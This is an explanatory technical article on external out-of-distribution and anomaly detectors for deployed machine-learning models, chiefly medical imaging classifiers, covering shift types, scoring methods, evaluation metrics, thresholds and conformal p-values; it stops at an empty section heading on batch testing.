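# External out-of-distribution and anomaly detectors for deployed machine-learning models, especially in medicine

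## What an external detector is and what it looks for

A machine-learning model learns a task from examples, and its measured accuracy holds only for new cases that resemble those examples. Most models give no warning when a case doesn't resemble them. An external out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a second model, trained separately from the primary model, which does the clinical or industrial work. The detector compares new inputs with the primary model's training data and flags those that look too different. A case is OOD if it comes from a different statistical population than the training data, and in-distribution otherwise.

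Suppose a primary model classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and its developers trained it on clean photographs. A surgeon then draws on the skin around a mole with purple ink, and the model is given a photograph of that mole. It returns a confident answer, such as "malignant, 93%", because it must divide its confidence between two labels and has no third output for unfamiliar pictures.

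The 93% is invented, but ink does make real classifiers less accurate. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained such a classifier on ink-free images, and its accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on lesions with purple ink and by 9 on lesions with black ink. A commercial product can fail in a similar way. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of a melanoma classifier approved for the European market on the same 130 lesions with and without violet surgical marker. With the marker, its specificity, the share of benign moles that it correctly cleared, dropped from 84.1% to 45.8%. A possible explanation given in the study is that many melanoma images in the training set already had ink on them, so the network had come to associate ink with cancer.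 If so, inked images were not new to the network, and a detector that looks only for unfamiliar images might not have flagged any of the marked moles.

### From photograph to decision

With a detector in place, the inked photograph goes to both models. The primary model outputs a probability of malignancy. The detector has learned what the training photographs look like and doesn't need to have learned anything about cancer. It outputs one number, the anomaly score, which is higher when the photograph looks less like the training data.

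Somebody has to choose a threshold for that score in advance, commonly by running the detector on ordinary photographs it did not learn from and picking a value that 95% of them score below. When a new photograph scores below the threshold, the clinic uses the primary model's answer as usual. When it scores above, the software withholds the answer or marks it as doubtful, and a dermatologist reads the photograph unaided. With this threshold, a clinic that takes 200 ordinary photographs a day will unnecessarily refer about ten of them to the dermatologist.

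A run of flags calls for a different response than a single flag, because the cause may lie in the clinic, such as a new camera or a new habit of marking moles before photographing them. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that after an alarm from continuous monitoring, the hospital look for the root cause and then decide on any correction, with the model's developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians working together.

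The flag concerns only the photograph. The primary model may still be right about an inked mole, or wrong about a mole in a flawless picture that no detector would flag.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of an external detector is about as old as the practical use of neural networks. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) argued that industry hesitated to use neural networks because nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine service. Bishop identified novel inputs as an important source of error, described a way to measure novelty, and studied how the reliability of a network's outputs varied with it, using the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines as the test application.

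Medical researchers took up novelty detection at the same time, but used it to find disease. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, built a statistical model of "normal" states in a medical signal and used departures from it to find epileptic seizures. Tarassenko, Hayton and colleagues (1995), in *Novelty detection for the identification of masses in mammograms*, had so few abnormal mammograms that an ordinary classifier trained on them would ignore the abnormal class. They therefore modelled mammograms without masses and searched new ones for anything that did not fit. Neither project's detector was monitoring another model. A flag on a mammogram meant a possible tumour, whereas a flag from Bishop's detector would have meant that the network should not be relied on for that input. The two uses rely on much the same methods,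 so their literatures still share techniques and much of their vocabulary.

Research on self-driving cars later returned to Bishop's purpose. A safety engineer can review source code line by line but cannot review hundreds of millions of learned weights, and the car industry's safety standard assumed that kind of review. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes a supervisor, a monitor that continuously checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. When it does not, control passes to a "safe track", a simpler program without machine learning that engineers can certify by conventional means. One test case trains the network on simulated sunny motorways and then adds fog or city streets. A follow-up paper, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*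 (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2021), describes the supervisor as part of a "safety cage", an architecture that lets the network reject inputs unlike its training data. In a hospital, the safe track is a doctor who reads the scan without the software, which is slower than running a fallback program and costs money.

### External detectors and internal scores

The 2019 driving paper illustrates its framework with two supervisors. The first subtracts the probability of the classifier's most likely class from one, so low confidence counts as a sign of an unfamiliar image. This is an internal score, a signal computed from the outputs or hidden layers of the primary model. The second is an autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild the training images. It is an external detector, meaning a separate network that evaluates the inputs independently of the primary model.

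Internal scores take little extra computation because the primary model has already done most of it, but they depend on the model they are supposed to check. When Henriksson and colleagues ranked images by the classifier's uncertainty, they still found errors among the least uncertain images. In the 2021 tests, where both supervisors were internal scores, detection generally improved as the underlying network became more accurate, so it tended to be worse for poorer networks, which need more supervision.

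Papers differ on which detectors count as external. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) uses the term for any monitor that leaves the primary model unmodified, even if it reads that model's hidden layers. Anthony and colleagues use a narrower definition, but one of their five external methods, a probability model called RealNVP, takes its inputs from a hidden layer of the primary model.

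Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* that the radiology products which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared, and which hospitals use, are all black boxes. A hospital cannot read a product's weights or hidden layers, so it cannot compute most internal scores. If the product outputs only "bleeding" or "no bleeding", the hospital has no probability to work with either. It can still run its own second model alongside the product on the same scans.

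Even then, a detector needs a reference set to define what counts as familiar, and the vendor's training data are usually as inaccessible as the weights. The hospital can substitute its own scans, for instance those from a period when it had checked that the product worked well. The detector then measures how far new scans are from those scans, and the hospital can only guess whether the product's training data included similar ones.

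Fang and colleagues monitored a commercial product that looks for bleeding in the skull. They trained five networks on the same task, using up to 18,370 head scans, and counted how many agreed with the product on each scan. When few agree, the radiologist sets the product's answer aside and reads the scan in the conventional way. This is an external monitor but not an OOD detector, because a small, faint bleed of a familiar type also makes the networks disagree. The product can still be wrong when all five networks agree with it. Across 2,919 scans, the FDA-cleared product made 592 errors, and all five networks made the same error in 138 of those, nearly a quarter.

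### One case or a whole batch

Some changes show only across a collection of images. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, describe a program that screens photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. Its makers validate it on images from many hospitals, with better and worse cameras and patients of several ethnic groups. A clinic then adopts it in a district where one of those groups predominates, or where the camera is one of the worse ones. Every image from that clinic closely resembles some in the original data, so a detector that scores images one at a time has nothing to flag, even though the mix of images has changed.

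A batch detector takes many cases at once, perhaps a month's worth, and tests statistically whether they and the reference cases could have come from the same distribution. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* defines the task this way and, for most of its experiments, builds the sets it compares from 4,000 images. The aim there is to tell a developer or hospital administrator that the data have changed enough to justify retraining the model or taking it offline.

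Neither approach replaces the other. A single-case detector can stop the inked photograph before anyone acts on the diagnosis. One inked photograph among thousands would barely affect a batch test, and many patients already have their results by the time the test raises an alarm over a change in the mixture.

### The kinds of shift

The training data follow a joint distribution p(x, y), where x is the input and y is the label, or correct answer. A shift is any difference between that distribution and the distribution of the data the model receives in deployment. Shifts have different names depending on which part of the distribution has changed.

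Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the relation between input and label, p(y|x), stays the same. The inked mole is an example, since ink does not make a mole malignant. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives another example, in which doctors order a certain blood test less often after a screening routine is revised. This matters if the model relies heavily on that test.

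Semantic shift occurs when a case belongs to a class absent from training, so none of the model's possible answers is correct. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a clear example. When the developers gave their report-drafting radiology model an artificial X-ray containing an apple-shaped opacity, it confidently labelled the apple a prosthesis, the nearest thing it had learned.

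In a subgroup shift, as at the retinal clinic, the mix of patients changes although each patient resembles someone in the training data. This is formally a covariate shift too, but it can't be detected by examining patients one at a time.

Label shift is a change in how common the disease is, p(y), while the disease looks the same in those who have it. If the new prevalence is known, Bayes' rule can correct the model's probabilities, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* explains. Suppose half the training patients had the disease, but only one in twenty patients at the new clinic does. An output of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The starting odds fell from 1 to 1 in training to 1 to 19 at the clinic, so the corrected odds are 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%.

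In real cases, prevalence rarely changes alone. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* gives the example of a model for deep vein thrombosis that was developed in hospital patients and had lower sensitivity and specificity in primary care patients. A change in prevalence alone cannot explain this, because sensitivity is measured only among people with the disease and specificity only among people without it. The patients themselves, or the way doctors examined them, must also have differed.

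Concept drift is a change over time in p(y|x), the relation between input and label. Suppose a model predicts death from laboratory values, and a new drug halves mortality among patients with the same values as before. The predicted risks are now far too high, but a detector that checks only inputs can't catch this because the inputs haven't changed. The usual real example is COVID-19, which made models of hospital occupancy less accurate when severe cases rose and people with milder illness stayed away. That also changed the mix of patients, so an input detector might have caught part of the shift.

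Shifts of these kinds are not necessarily harmful. A harmful shift is one that worsens a stated measure of the primary model's performance, so whether a shift counts as harmful can depend on the measure chosen. In the retinal data of Koch and colleagues, the model's accuracy at detecting disease that needs referral was 94% in patients without other recorded conditions and 90% in patients with them, but its sensitivity was 58% in the first group and 82% in the second. If a growing share of a clinic's patients had other conditions, the model's overall accuracy would fall, but it would miss a smaller share of the patients who needed referral.

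### Near, far, and how to score a detector

Researchers also grade OOD cases by difficulty. Far-OOD cases are plainly different from the training data. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the example of chest X-rays mistakenly given to a system for retinal photographs, which may still output a probability of eye disease. Near-OOD cases are hard to tell from the training data, such as an image with a small ink mark or a patient slightly older than most in the sample. Detectors do much better on far-OOD cases. In *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, Azizmalayeri (2026) compared existing methods on tables of patient data and found that they caught obvious cases but struggled with subtler shifts. Researchers have no agreed boundary between near and far, and similarity to the training data does not always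 predict difficulty, as later experiments with ink of different colours show.

Two numbers are most common in reported results, and an example with five photographs can explain both. The detector has ranked the photographs from most to least unusual.

| Photograph | Anomaly score | True status |
|---|---|---|
| Mole with purple ink | 0.9 | OOD |
| Mole under thick hair | 0.7 | in-distribution |
| Mole beside a colour chart | 0.6 | OOD |
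| Ordinary mole | 0.3 | in-distribution |
| Ordinary mole | 0.1 | in-distribution |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector ranks a random out-of-distribution (OOD) case as more unusual than a random in-distribution case. Ranking cases at random would give 0.5 on average. Suppose a detector scores two OOD photographs, one of an inked mole and one with a colour chart in it, and three in-distribution photographs. Pairing each OOD photograph with each in-distribution one makes six pairs. If the detector ranks the inked mole above all three in-distribution photographs and the colour-chart photograph above two of them, it orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is about 0.83.

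FPR95 is the share of OOD cases accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution cases. With only three in-distribution cases here, the threshold has to accept them all, so it sits just above 0.7. The colour-chart picture then passes and the inked mole does not, so FPR95 is 50%. The same ranking can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. FPR95 is easy to confuse with FNR95, which the driving papers use for the share of outliers missed when the supervisor rejects 95% of the normal data. FNR95 is zero on these five photographs.

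Neither number reflects how rare OOD cases are. Suppose 10 photographs in 1,000 are OOD, and a detector catches 8 of them while accepting 95% of the other 990. It flags about 58 photographs, roughly 50 of them ordinary.

A further gap, which matters more for medicine, is that AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a detector separates two sets of data, regardless of how the primary model performs on either. Henriksson and colleagues tried to account for the primary model by plotting its error rate on accepted inputs against the share of inputs accepted, but they counted every answer on an outlier as an error. This is fair when a network trained to recognize ten kinds of object receives an eleventh, but not for the skin classifier, because an inked mole is still either benign or malignant and the answer may be correct. Black ink lowered the accuracy of Anthony and colleagues' classifier by 9 points,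 so a perfect detector of black ink would have sent many correct diagnoses back to the dermatologist along with the wrong ones.

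## How detectors score a single case

A single-case detector's anomaly scores depend largely on what its developers trained and on which data, so the same ink mark can raise one detector's score sharply and barely change another's. In the formulas below, x is the new input and a higher score means a more unusual input, so some signs are reversed from the original papers.

### The internal scores they compete with

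External detectors have to beat internal scores, which cost almost nothing. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, use as their baseline:

s(x) = −max_c f_c(x)

Here f_c(x) is the probability the primary model gives to class c. A case whose predicted class has a probability of 55% scores −0.55, so it ranks as more anomalous than one at 93%, which scores −0.93.

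The energy score starts one step earlier, from the logits, which are the raw class scores that the model converts into probabilities:

E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(ℓ_c(x))

Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* that familiar inputs tend to have lower energy. If the skin classifier gives one photograph logits of 2.6 for "malignant" and 0 for "benign", the probabilities are 93% and 7%. A second photograph with logits of 12.6 and 10 gets the same probabilities, because only the difference between the logits matters. The maximum softmax probability therefore cannot separate the two photographs. Their energies are −2.67 and −12.67, so the energy score rates the first as much more unusual.

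### Distance in feature space

Before an image network gives an answer, a part of it called the encoder converts the image into a list of numbers called features, often several hundred of them. Similar images tend to have similar features, so a detector can measure how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images. This distance is an internal score if the features come from the primary model's own encoder. A hospital without access to that encoder can apply the same formulas to features from a separate one, which makes the detector external.

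Straight-line distance is a poor measure of oddity, because some features vary more than others. Suppose an encoder produces only two features. Over the training photographs both average zero, the first has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 1, and they are uncorrelated. One new photograph lands at (4, 0) and another at (0, 3). In ordinary distance the second is nearer to the average, 3 against 4. The Mahalanobis distance, which dates from 1936, divides each squared deviation by the variance of its feature:

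(4, 0): 4²/4 + 0²/1 = 4

(0, 3): 0²/4 + 3²/1 = 9

The nearer photograph is therefore more unusual. If the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 14% of ordinary photographs have a squared distance above 4, and only about 1% have one above 9.

Real features are correlated, and most training sets contain several classes. The detector therefore stores the average feature vector μ_c of each class, plus one covariance matrix V, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For an input with features z, the score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

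s(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The developer runs the training cases through an existing encoder once and computes the averages, so no network has to be trained. Unusual values raise the score, and so do unusual combinations, such as one high feature and one low feature when the two normally rise together. A drawback of dividing by variance is that a large change in a direction that varies a lot in training adds little to the score. Anthony and colleagues suspect that this is why some ink colours are not detected.

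The formula assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Many encoders violate this assumption. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested 44 image classifiers and attributed much of the problem to the length of the feature vector. In some classifiers, the length varied far more than a Gaussian cloud would allow, so images with long vectors scored high and images with short ones scored low, whether familiar or not. Plain black images often produce short vectors, so the detector can mistake them for familiar images. One affected classifier had 87.1% accuracy on its own task but let through 58.2% of OOD images at the usual threshold. Another, with 84.5% accuracy, let through 31.3%. Müller and Hein propose scaling every feature vector to length one before computing the averages and the covariance matrix.

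An older fix, the relative Mahalanobis distance, takes the squared distance to each class average and subtracts the squared distance to the average of all training images. This tends to cancel out oddities that push an image away from every class equally, leaving a score that is more specific to the classes. It was designed for near-OOD cases.

Nearest-neighbour scores drop the Gaussian assumption altogether. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a normality test on a classifier's features and found that no class passed it. Their detector scales the features to length one and takes the distance to the k-th nearest training case:

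s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

If one class forms two separate clusters in feature space, the class average falls in the empty gap between them. A photograph that lands near that average has a small Mahalanobis distance and so appears ordinary by that measure, but its nearest-neighbour score is high because all its neighbours are far away.

The choice of k matters when the training set contains a few outliers. If it includes three inked photographs, a new inked photograph will have three close neighbours, but its fiftieth-nearest neighbour will still be far away. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for a ten-class problem with 50,000 training images. The detector must store the features of every training case, whereas the Mahalanobis method stores only the averages and one matrix. Storage is the main burden, since current search software finds neighbours within milliseconds even among billions of images.

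### Ready-made medical encoders

A distance score can use an encoder trained by someone other than the hospital or the product's vendor. In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly used encoders already trained on large collections of medical images. Some of these are vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and place an image and its description close together in one feature space. A detector can then measure how well an image matches the name of a disease.

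Kahya and colleagues do this for whole-slide images, the very large scans of tissue that pathologists read. Suppose the primary model distinguishes two types of lung cancer. For each type, the detector encodes sentences such as "the pathology image shows lung adenocarcinoma", with several synonyms for the disease, and averages the results into a text prototype. It also encodes one example slide of that type as an image prototype. It then mixes the two in equal parts and scales the result to length one, which gives a prototype w_c for class c. A new slide with features z gets the score

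s(x) = −max_c (z · w_c)

where the dot product measures the similarity of two vectors of length one. A slide that matches neither cancer well gets a high score.

Kahya and colleagues use two encoders, TITAN and CONCH. TITAN summarizes a whole slide in one vector, while CONCH encodes small patches. Most patches may show fat or healthy tissue irrelevant to the diagnosis, so with CONCH the detector averages only the ten patches that best match each class.

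This approach needs no training and only one example slide per class. It suits semantic shift, such as a disease missing from the primary model's list. It is less useful for detecting covariate shift, because the text prototype contains no information about the scanners or stains in the primary model's training data, and a single example slide adds very little.

Yue, Treanor and colleagues (2026), in *DBMF*, combine text matching with a Mahalanobis distance for images from endoscopy, the examination of the gut with a camera. They train the encoders on images of healthy tissue, each paired with a phrase that names a normal class. If m_c is the scaled similarity between a new image and the phrase for class c, the text score is

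S_t = Σ_c m_c − 2 max_c m_c

An image with matches of 8, 1 and 0 clearly fits one class and scores 9 − 16 = −7. An image with matches of 3, 3 and 3 fits no class better than the others and scores 9 − 6 = 3. Yue and colleagues put S_t and the Mahalanobis score S_v on a common scale and add them, S = S_t + ωS_v, with a weight ω between 1 and 3. Their OOD images show disease or treatment, so a flag often indicates a possible finding, as in the 1995 mammogram work.

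Pretrained encoders are harder to test fairly. Anthony and colleagues left them out of their comparison of 40 methods because large-scale pretraining had probably included the public test images or similar artefacts. An encoder that has already learned from thousands of inked moles may easily separate them from unmarked ones in a test, but that would be weak evidence that it can detect artefacts it has not seen.

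### Probability density

A density model estimates p(x), which is high where training cases are common and low where they are rare. The score is −log p(x), so rarer cases score higher. This is the oldest approach, and Bishop used it to measure novelty in 1994. Kernel density estimation, from the 1960s, centres a small bump on every training case and adds them up. It often fails on images because even similar images lie far apart when each has thousands of pixels.

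Normalizing flows are the modern version. A flow is a network that learns a reversible transformation from the training data to a standard Gaussian cloud, whose density is known exactly. In the two-feature example, halving the first feature would be enough, because it reduces the variance from 4 to 1. A flow can also straighten curved or lopsided clouds, which no fixed rescaling can do. If the flow turns x into z, then

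log p(x) = log p_Z(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

where p_Z is the standard Gaussian density. The last term corrects for stretching. When the flow halves a feature, the original data were spread over twice the width and were half as dense, so the term is log ½, or about −0.69.

The difficulty is to find a transformation that is flexible and still easy to reverse. Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, use a design called RealNVP, which works in coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, leaves the first part alone, and stretches and shifts the second:

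y₁ = x₁

y₂ = x₂ · exp(a(x₁)) + b(x₁)

Two small networks compute the stretch a and the shift b from the first part, x₁. Because x₁ comes through unchanged, the model can compute a and b again and undo the step. The stretching term takes little computation because it is the sum of the values in a. Lotfi and colleagues stack four such layers and train them to maximize the average log p(x) of the training cases. The flow itself needs no diagnoses or OOD images.

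Their flow takes features from the primary model as input, rather than pixels, so a hospital cannot attach it to a closed product. They chose features because a density model of raw pixels tends to capture low-level image statistics instead of content. As a result, density models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles can assign higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs themselves, as Hendrycks and colleagues observed. The section on theory explains why.

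### Reconstruction error

In an autoencoder, an encoder reduces each image to a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from the list. The score is the difference between the input and the rebuilt image x̂:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

The network was trained on clean skin photographs, so it has not learned to reconstruct purple ink. It will probably fill the inked area with something closer to skin colour, which produces a large error at those pixels. The pixel-by-pixel difference between the photograph and its reconstruction also shows where the anomaly is, which has made the method popular in medical imaging.

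How well an autoencoder detects anomalies depends on how much it has to compress each image. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) describes the two extremes. With no compression, the autoencoder copies its input, including any ink, so the error is always zero. If it must compress each image into a single value, the best it can do is return the average image, so every ordinary variation looks like an anomaly. The right amount of compression lies between these extremes and is hard to choose using ordinary images alone.

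In *Detecting Outliers with Foreign Patch Interpolation*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2020) object to scoring a case by differences in pixel brightness, because these measure how visible an oddity is, not how much it matters. A faint change in the shape of an organ may alter a few pixels slightly, while a harmless bright marker alters many pixels a lot.

Detectors based on diffusion models use noise instead of a bottleneck. Anthony and colleagues trained one in the standard way: they added random noise to ordinary images, in amounts that grew over 1,000 steps, and trained a network to predict the noise ε that they had added:

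loss = ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

Here xₜ is the image after t steps of noise and ε̂ is the network's prediction. To score a new image, this kind of detector adds noise to it, has the network remove the noise, and compares the result with the original. Anthony and colleagues measured the difference with both mean squared error and LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look.

With this noise schedule, an image at step 250 is about half noise by variance. Fine detail is gone by then, and the network fills it in from what it learned about ordinary images. The amount of noise plays the same role as the bottleneck. Too little leaves the ink in the result, while too much may cause the network to generate a different mole.

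Diffusion models can also memorize individual training images. If a test set contains copies of those images, the model rebuilds them unusually well, which makes the detector look better than it is. Anthony and colleagues therefore removed duplicates from the skin dataset before training.

Reconstruction can also fail on ordinary images, because autoencoders blur fine detail that may be irrelevant to the primary model. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, an undated set of slides by Koutsoukos on self-driving systems, proposes multiplying the error at each pixel by a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that influence the primary model's output. Errors in the background then count for less. This version also needs access to the primary model, because the map has to come from it.

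### One-class models

The distance scores use an existing encoder unchanged, whereas a one-class model trains the encoder to place ordinary cases close together. This approach builds on support vector data description (SVDD), from 2004, which finds the smallest sphere that encloses most of the training data. SVDD compares training cases in pairs, so its computation time grows at least with the square of their number, and its users usually had to design the features by hand.

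Ruff and colleagues replaced the hand-made features with a neural network φ and called the result Deep SVDD. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average squared distance of n ordinary cases from a fixed centre c, plus a small penalty on large weights:

minimize (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + penalty

The score of a new case x is the squared distance between its network output φ(x) and the point c, s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖². To map very different ordinary images to c, the network has to extract features they share. An image that lacks those features should be mapped further away.

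The network can minimise this objective perfectly but uselessly by sending every image to c, which makes all distances zero. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and prove that some design choices allow it. If the centre can move during training, training can set all the weights to zero and place the centre at the network's constant output. Before this training begins, they therefore fix c at the network's average output. They also remove the bias terms, the constants added in each layer, because these can let a network output c for any input. In their test, Anthony and colleagues first trained an autoencoder to reconstruct skin images, then trained its encoder to gather the images around a centre in 32 dimensions.

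Even without collapse, a sphere may describe the data badly. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that training pulls cases towards the centre but does nothing to spread them evenly, so the sphere can contain large regions with no ordinary cases. An odd image that falls into one of these regions gets a low anomaly score. Tan and colleagues add that without examples of outliers, the network may learn to emphasize the wrong features, such as differences among healthy patients.

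### Learning from outliers

Outlier exposure supplies those examples. Hendrycks and colleagues train a model on its ordinary task and, at the same time, on a large and varied set of inputs that do not belong to it:

minimize (average task loss on ordinary cases) + λ × (average outlier loss)

When the score is the maximum softmax probability, the outlier loss is lowest if the model gives every class the same probability. For the two-label skin classifier, the loss on a picture of a truck is 0.69 if the output is 50–50 and 1.37 if it is 93–7, so training moves the output for such pictures towards 50–50. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images.

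The method is useful only if it helps detect kinds of outliers that were absent from training, so Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on those. A classifier of house numbers, exposed to everyday photographs from the web during training, became better at flagging emojis and letters. For a classifier of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, average AUROC over several sets of unseen outliers rose from 0.893 to 0.978. Variety in the training outliers seems to matter. When they made outliers by adding noise to images, the network quickly memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else.

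This form of the method changes the primary model, so a hospital cannot apply it to a product it has bought. A separate detector can use the same idea. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) describes Deep SAD, an extension of Deep SVDD that pulls ordinary cases towards the centre and pushes known anomalies away from it.

A medical developer still has to find suitable outliers. Photographs of trucks may teach a network little about a small artefact on a scan, and Tan and colleagues argue that for subtle medical anomalies a relevant set is not always available. Their alternative, foreign patch interpolation, makes outliers out of healthy scans. The program picks a square region, between 10% and 40% of the image's width, and blends the same region of another person's scan into it. For every pixel i in the square,

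A′ᵢ = (1 − α)Aᵢ + αBᵢ

where A and B are the two scans and α is a random number between 0 and 1. A pixel with brightness 100 in the first scan and 200 in the second becomes 125 when α is 0.25. A network then learns to estimate α at every pixel, with zero as the correct answer outside the square. On a new scan, its estimate at each pixel is the anomaly score there, and pooling the estimates gives a score for the whole scan.

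Blending images of two healthy people who differ slightly in anatomy produces faint local defects of the kind the detector should catch. An even change across the whole image, such as a different contrast setting, looks like none of the training examples, so there is less reason to expect a high score. The network might also learn to detect the edges of the square. *Detecting Outliers with Poisson Image Interpolation* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2021) presents a successor that blends the patches more smoothly, and reports tests on chest X-rays and ultrasound images of fetal hearts.

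Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, train a detector on real outliers, but use very few. Their primary model outlines lung tumours on CT scans, and many of its likely failures are predictable. The hospital's image system may send it an abdominal scan by mistake, or it may outline a blood clot or an infection as a tumour. They collect as few as 20 scans of these expected kinds of outlier and 20 ordinary scans, and train a random forest to tell them apart. A random forest is a set of decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features.

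The detector cuts out four cubes around the places where the primary model found tumours and takes features from five levels of that model's encoder, 1,488 numbers per cube. Each of 1,000 trees then gives a probability that the cube comes from an OOD scan, and the score is the average:

s(x) = average of h_t(z_r) over all trees t and cubes r

Here h_t is the output of tree t and z_r is the features of cube r. If the primary model finds no tumour, there are no cubes to score. The scan then gets the maximum score of 1, because every scan meant for this software should show a tumour. Looking only near the supposed tumour helps to separate diseases of the same organ, which can look almost identical in a summary of the whole chest. It also makes the detector depend on the primary model's outlines and hidden layers. When staff don't know what kind of outlier to expect, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan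 recommend training one forest for each known kind and averaging the results.

### A second opinion

With the five networks that Fang and colleagues trained to check a brain-bleed product, the score is the share that disagree with the product's answer:

s(x) = 1 − (number of networks that agree with the product) / 5

The developers need scans with correct diagnoses to train the networks, whereas most of the other detectors need only ordinary scans. The score measures difficulty, so a strange scan scores high only if it makes the networks disagree with the product.

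The score can take only six values, and its meaning depends on the product's answer. If the product reports bleeding and two of the five networks agree, the radiologist should have less confidence in it than usual. If the product reports no bleeding and two agree, the radiologist's confidence should stay the same, and it should fall only when none agree. Fang and colleagues had the correct diagnoses, so they could check how often the product was right at each level of agreement before choosing these cut-offs with radiologists. The cut-offs therefore relate directly to the product's errors, unlike a threshold based only on how unfamiliar a case is.

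### Setting a threshold

Most of the other scores have no natural scale. A squared Mahalanobis distance of 9 is extreme with two Gaussian features, but with 512 the average is about 512. The developer therefore sets the threshold from the scores of held-out ordinary cases. With 1,000 such cases and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th score in ascending order, and the detector flags any case that scores above it.

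A threshold based on scores from the training cases would flag too many ordinary cases, because those scores are usually too low. An autoencoder reconstructs its training images better than new ones, and in a nearest-neighbour search every training case is its own closest neighbour, at distance zero. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) applies the same sorting rule to nearest-neighbour distances within the reference set. This saves data, but a developer must exclude each case's match with itself.

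The calculation uses no OOD cases, so the threshold controls the false-alarm rate among ordinary cases but leaves the share of missed OOD cases unknown. The false-alarm rate also applies only to cases like the held-out ones. If a clinic's new camera produces slightly warmer colours, the detector may flag far more than 5% of its photographs, even though the primary model handles them well.

### Conformal p-values

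A conformal p-value replaces the yes-or-no answer with a measure of how rare such a high score is among ordinary cases. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compute it from the rank of the new score among n held-out scores:

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

Suppose only two of 99 held-out photographs score at least as high as a new one. The new photograph's p-value is (1 + 2)/(99 + 1) = 0.03, so a clinic that flags every photograph with a p-value of 0.05 or less would flag it.

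If the new photograph is ordinary, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 3% chance of landing in the top three. In general, an ordinary case gets a p-value of t or less with probability at most t. The argument does not require Gaussian features or a good detector. Koutsoukos uses it with both autoencoder errors and Deep SVDD distances. Even a detector that produced random numbers would give false alarms at the promised rate, but it would flag OOD cases no more often than ordinary ones.

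The chance that a photograph with a p-value of 0.03 is ordinary depends partly on how common OOD photographs are and how highly the detector scores them. The p-value formula includes neither, so that chance is not necessarily 3%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of held-out cases, so with fewer than 19 held-out cases no photograph can have a p-value of 0.05 or lower.

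Bates and colleagues point out that the guarantee is an average over all the held-out sets a clinic might have drawn, but a clinic has only one. With 100 held-out cases and a nominal rate of 5%, the true long-run rate of false alarms lies between about 2% and 9% for nine clinics in ten. With 1,000 cases, it lies between about 4% and 6%. A clinic whose set produces too many false alarms will keep getting too many for as long as it uses that set. Bates and colleagues therefore also offer adjusted p-values that hold for a chosen share of clinics, say 90%, but a detector that uses them misses more OOD cases.

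Sharing one held-out set also links the p-values of different patients, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If the held-out scores happen to be low, every new case looks a little stranger than it should. This affects some ways of combining results from many cases, but Bates and colleagues prove that the common Benjamini–Hochberg method still keeps the expected share of ordinary cases among those flagged at or below a chosen limit, q. The clinic sorts its m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most qk/m, and flags those k cases. To flag ten of a day's 200 photographs with q at 10%, all ten need p-values of 0.005 or less, which is possible only with at least 199 held-out photographs.

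## How detectors test batches and streams of cases

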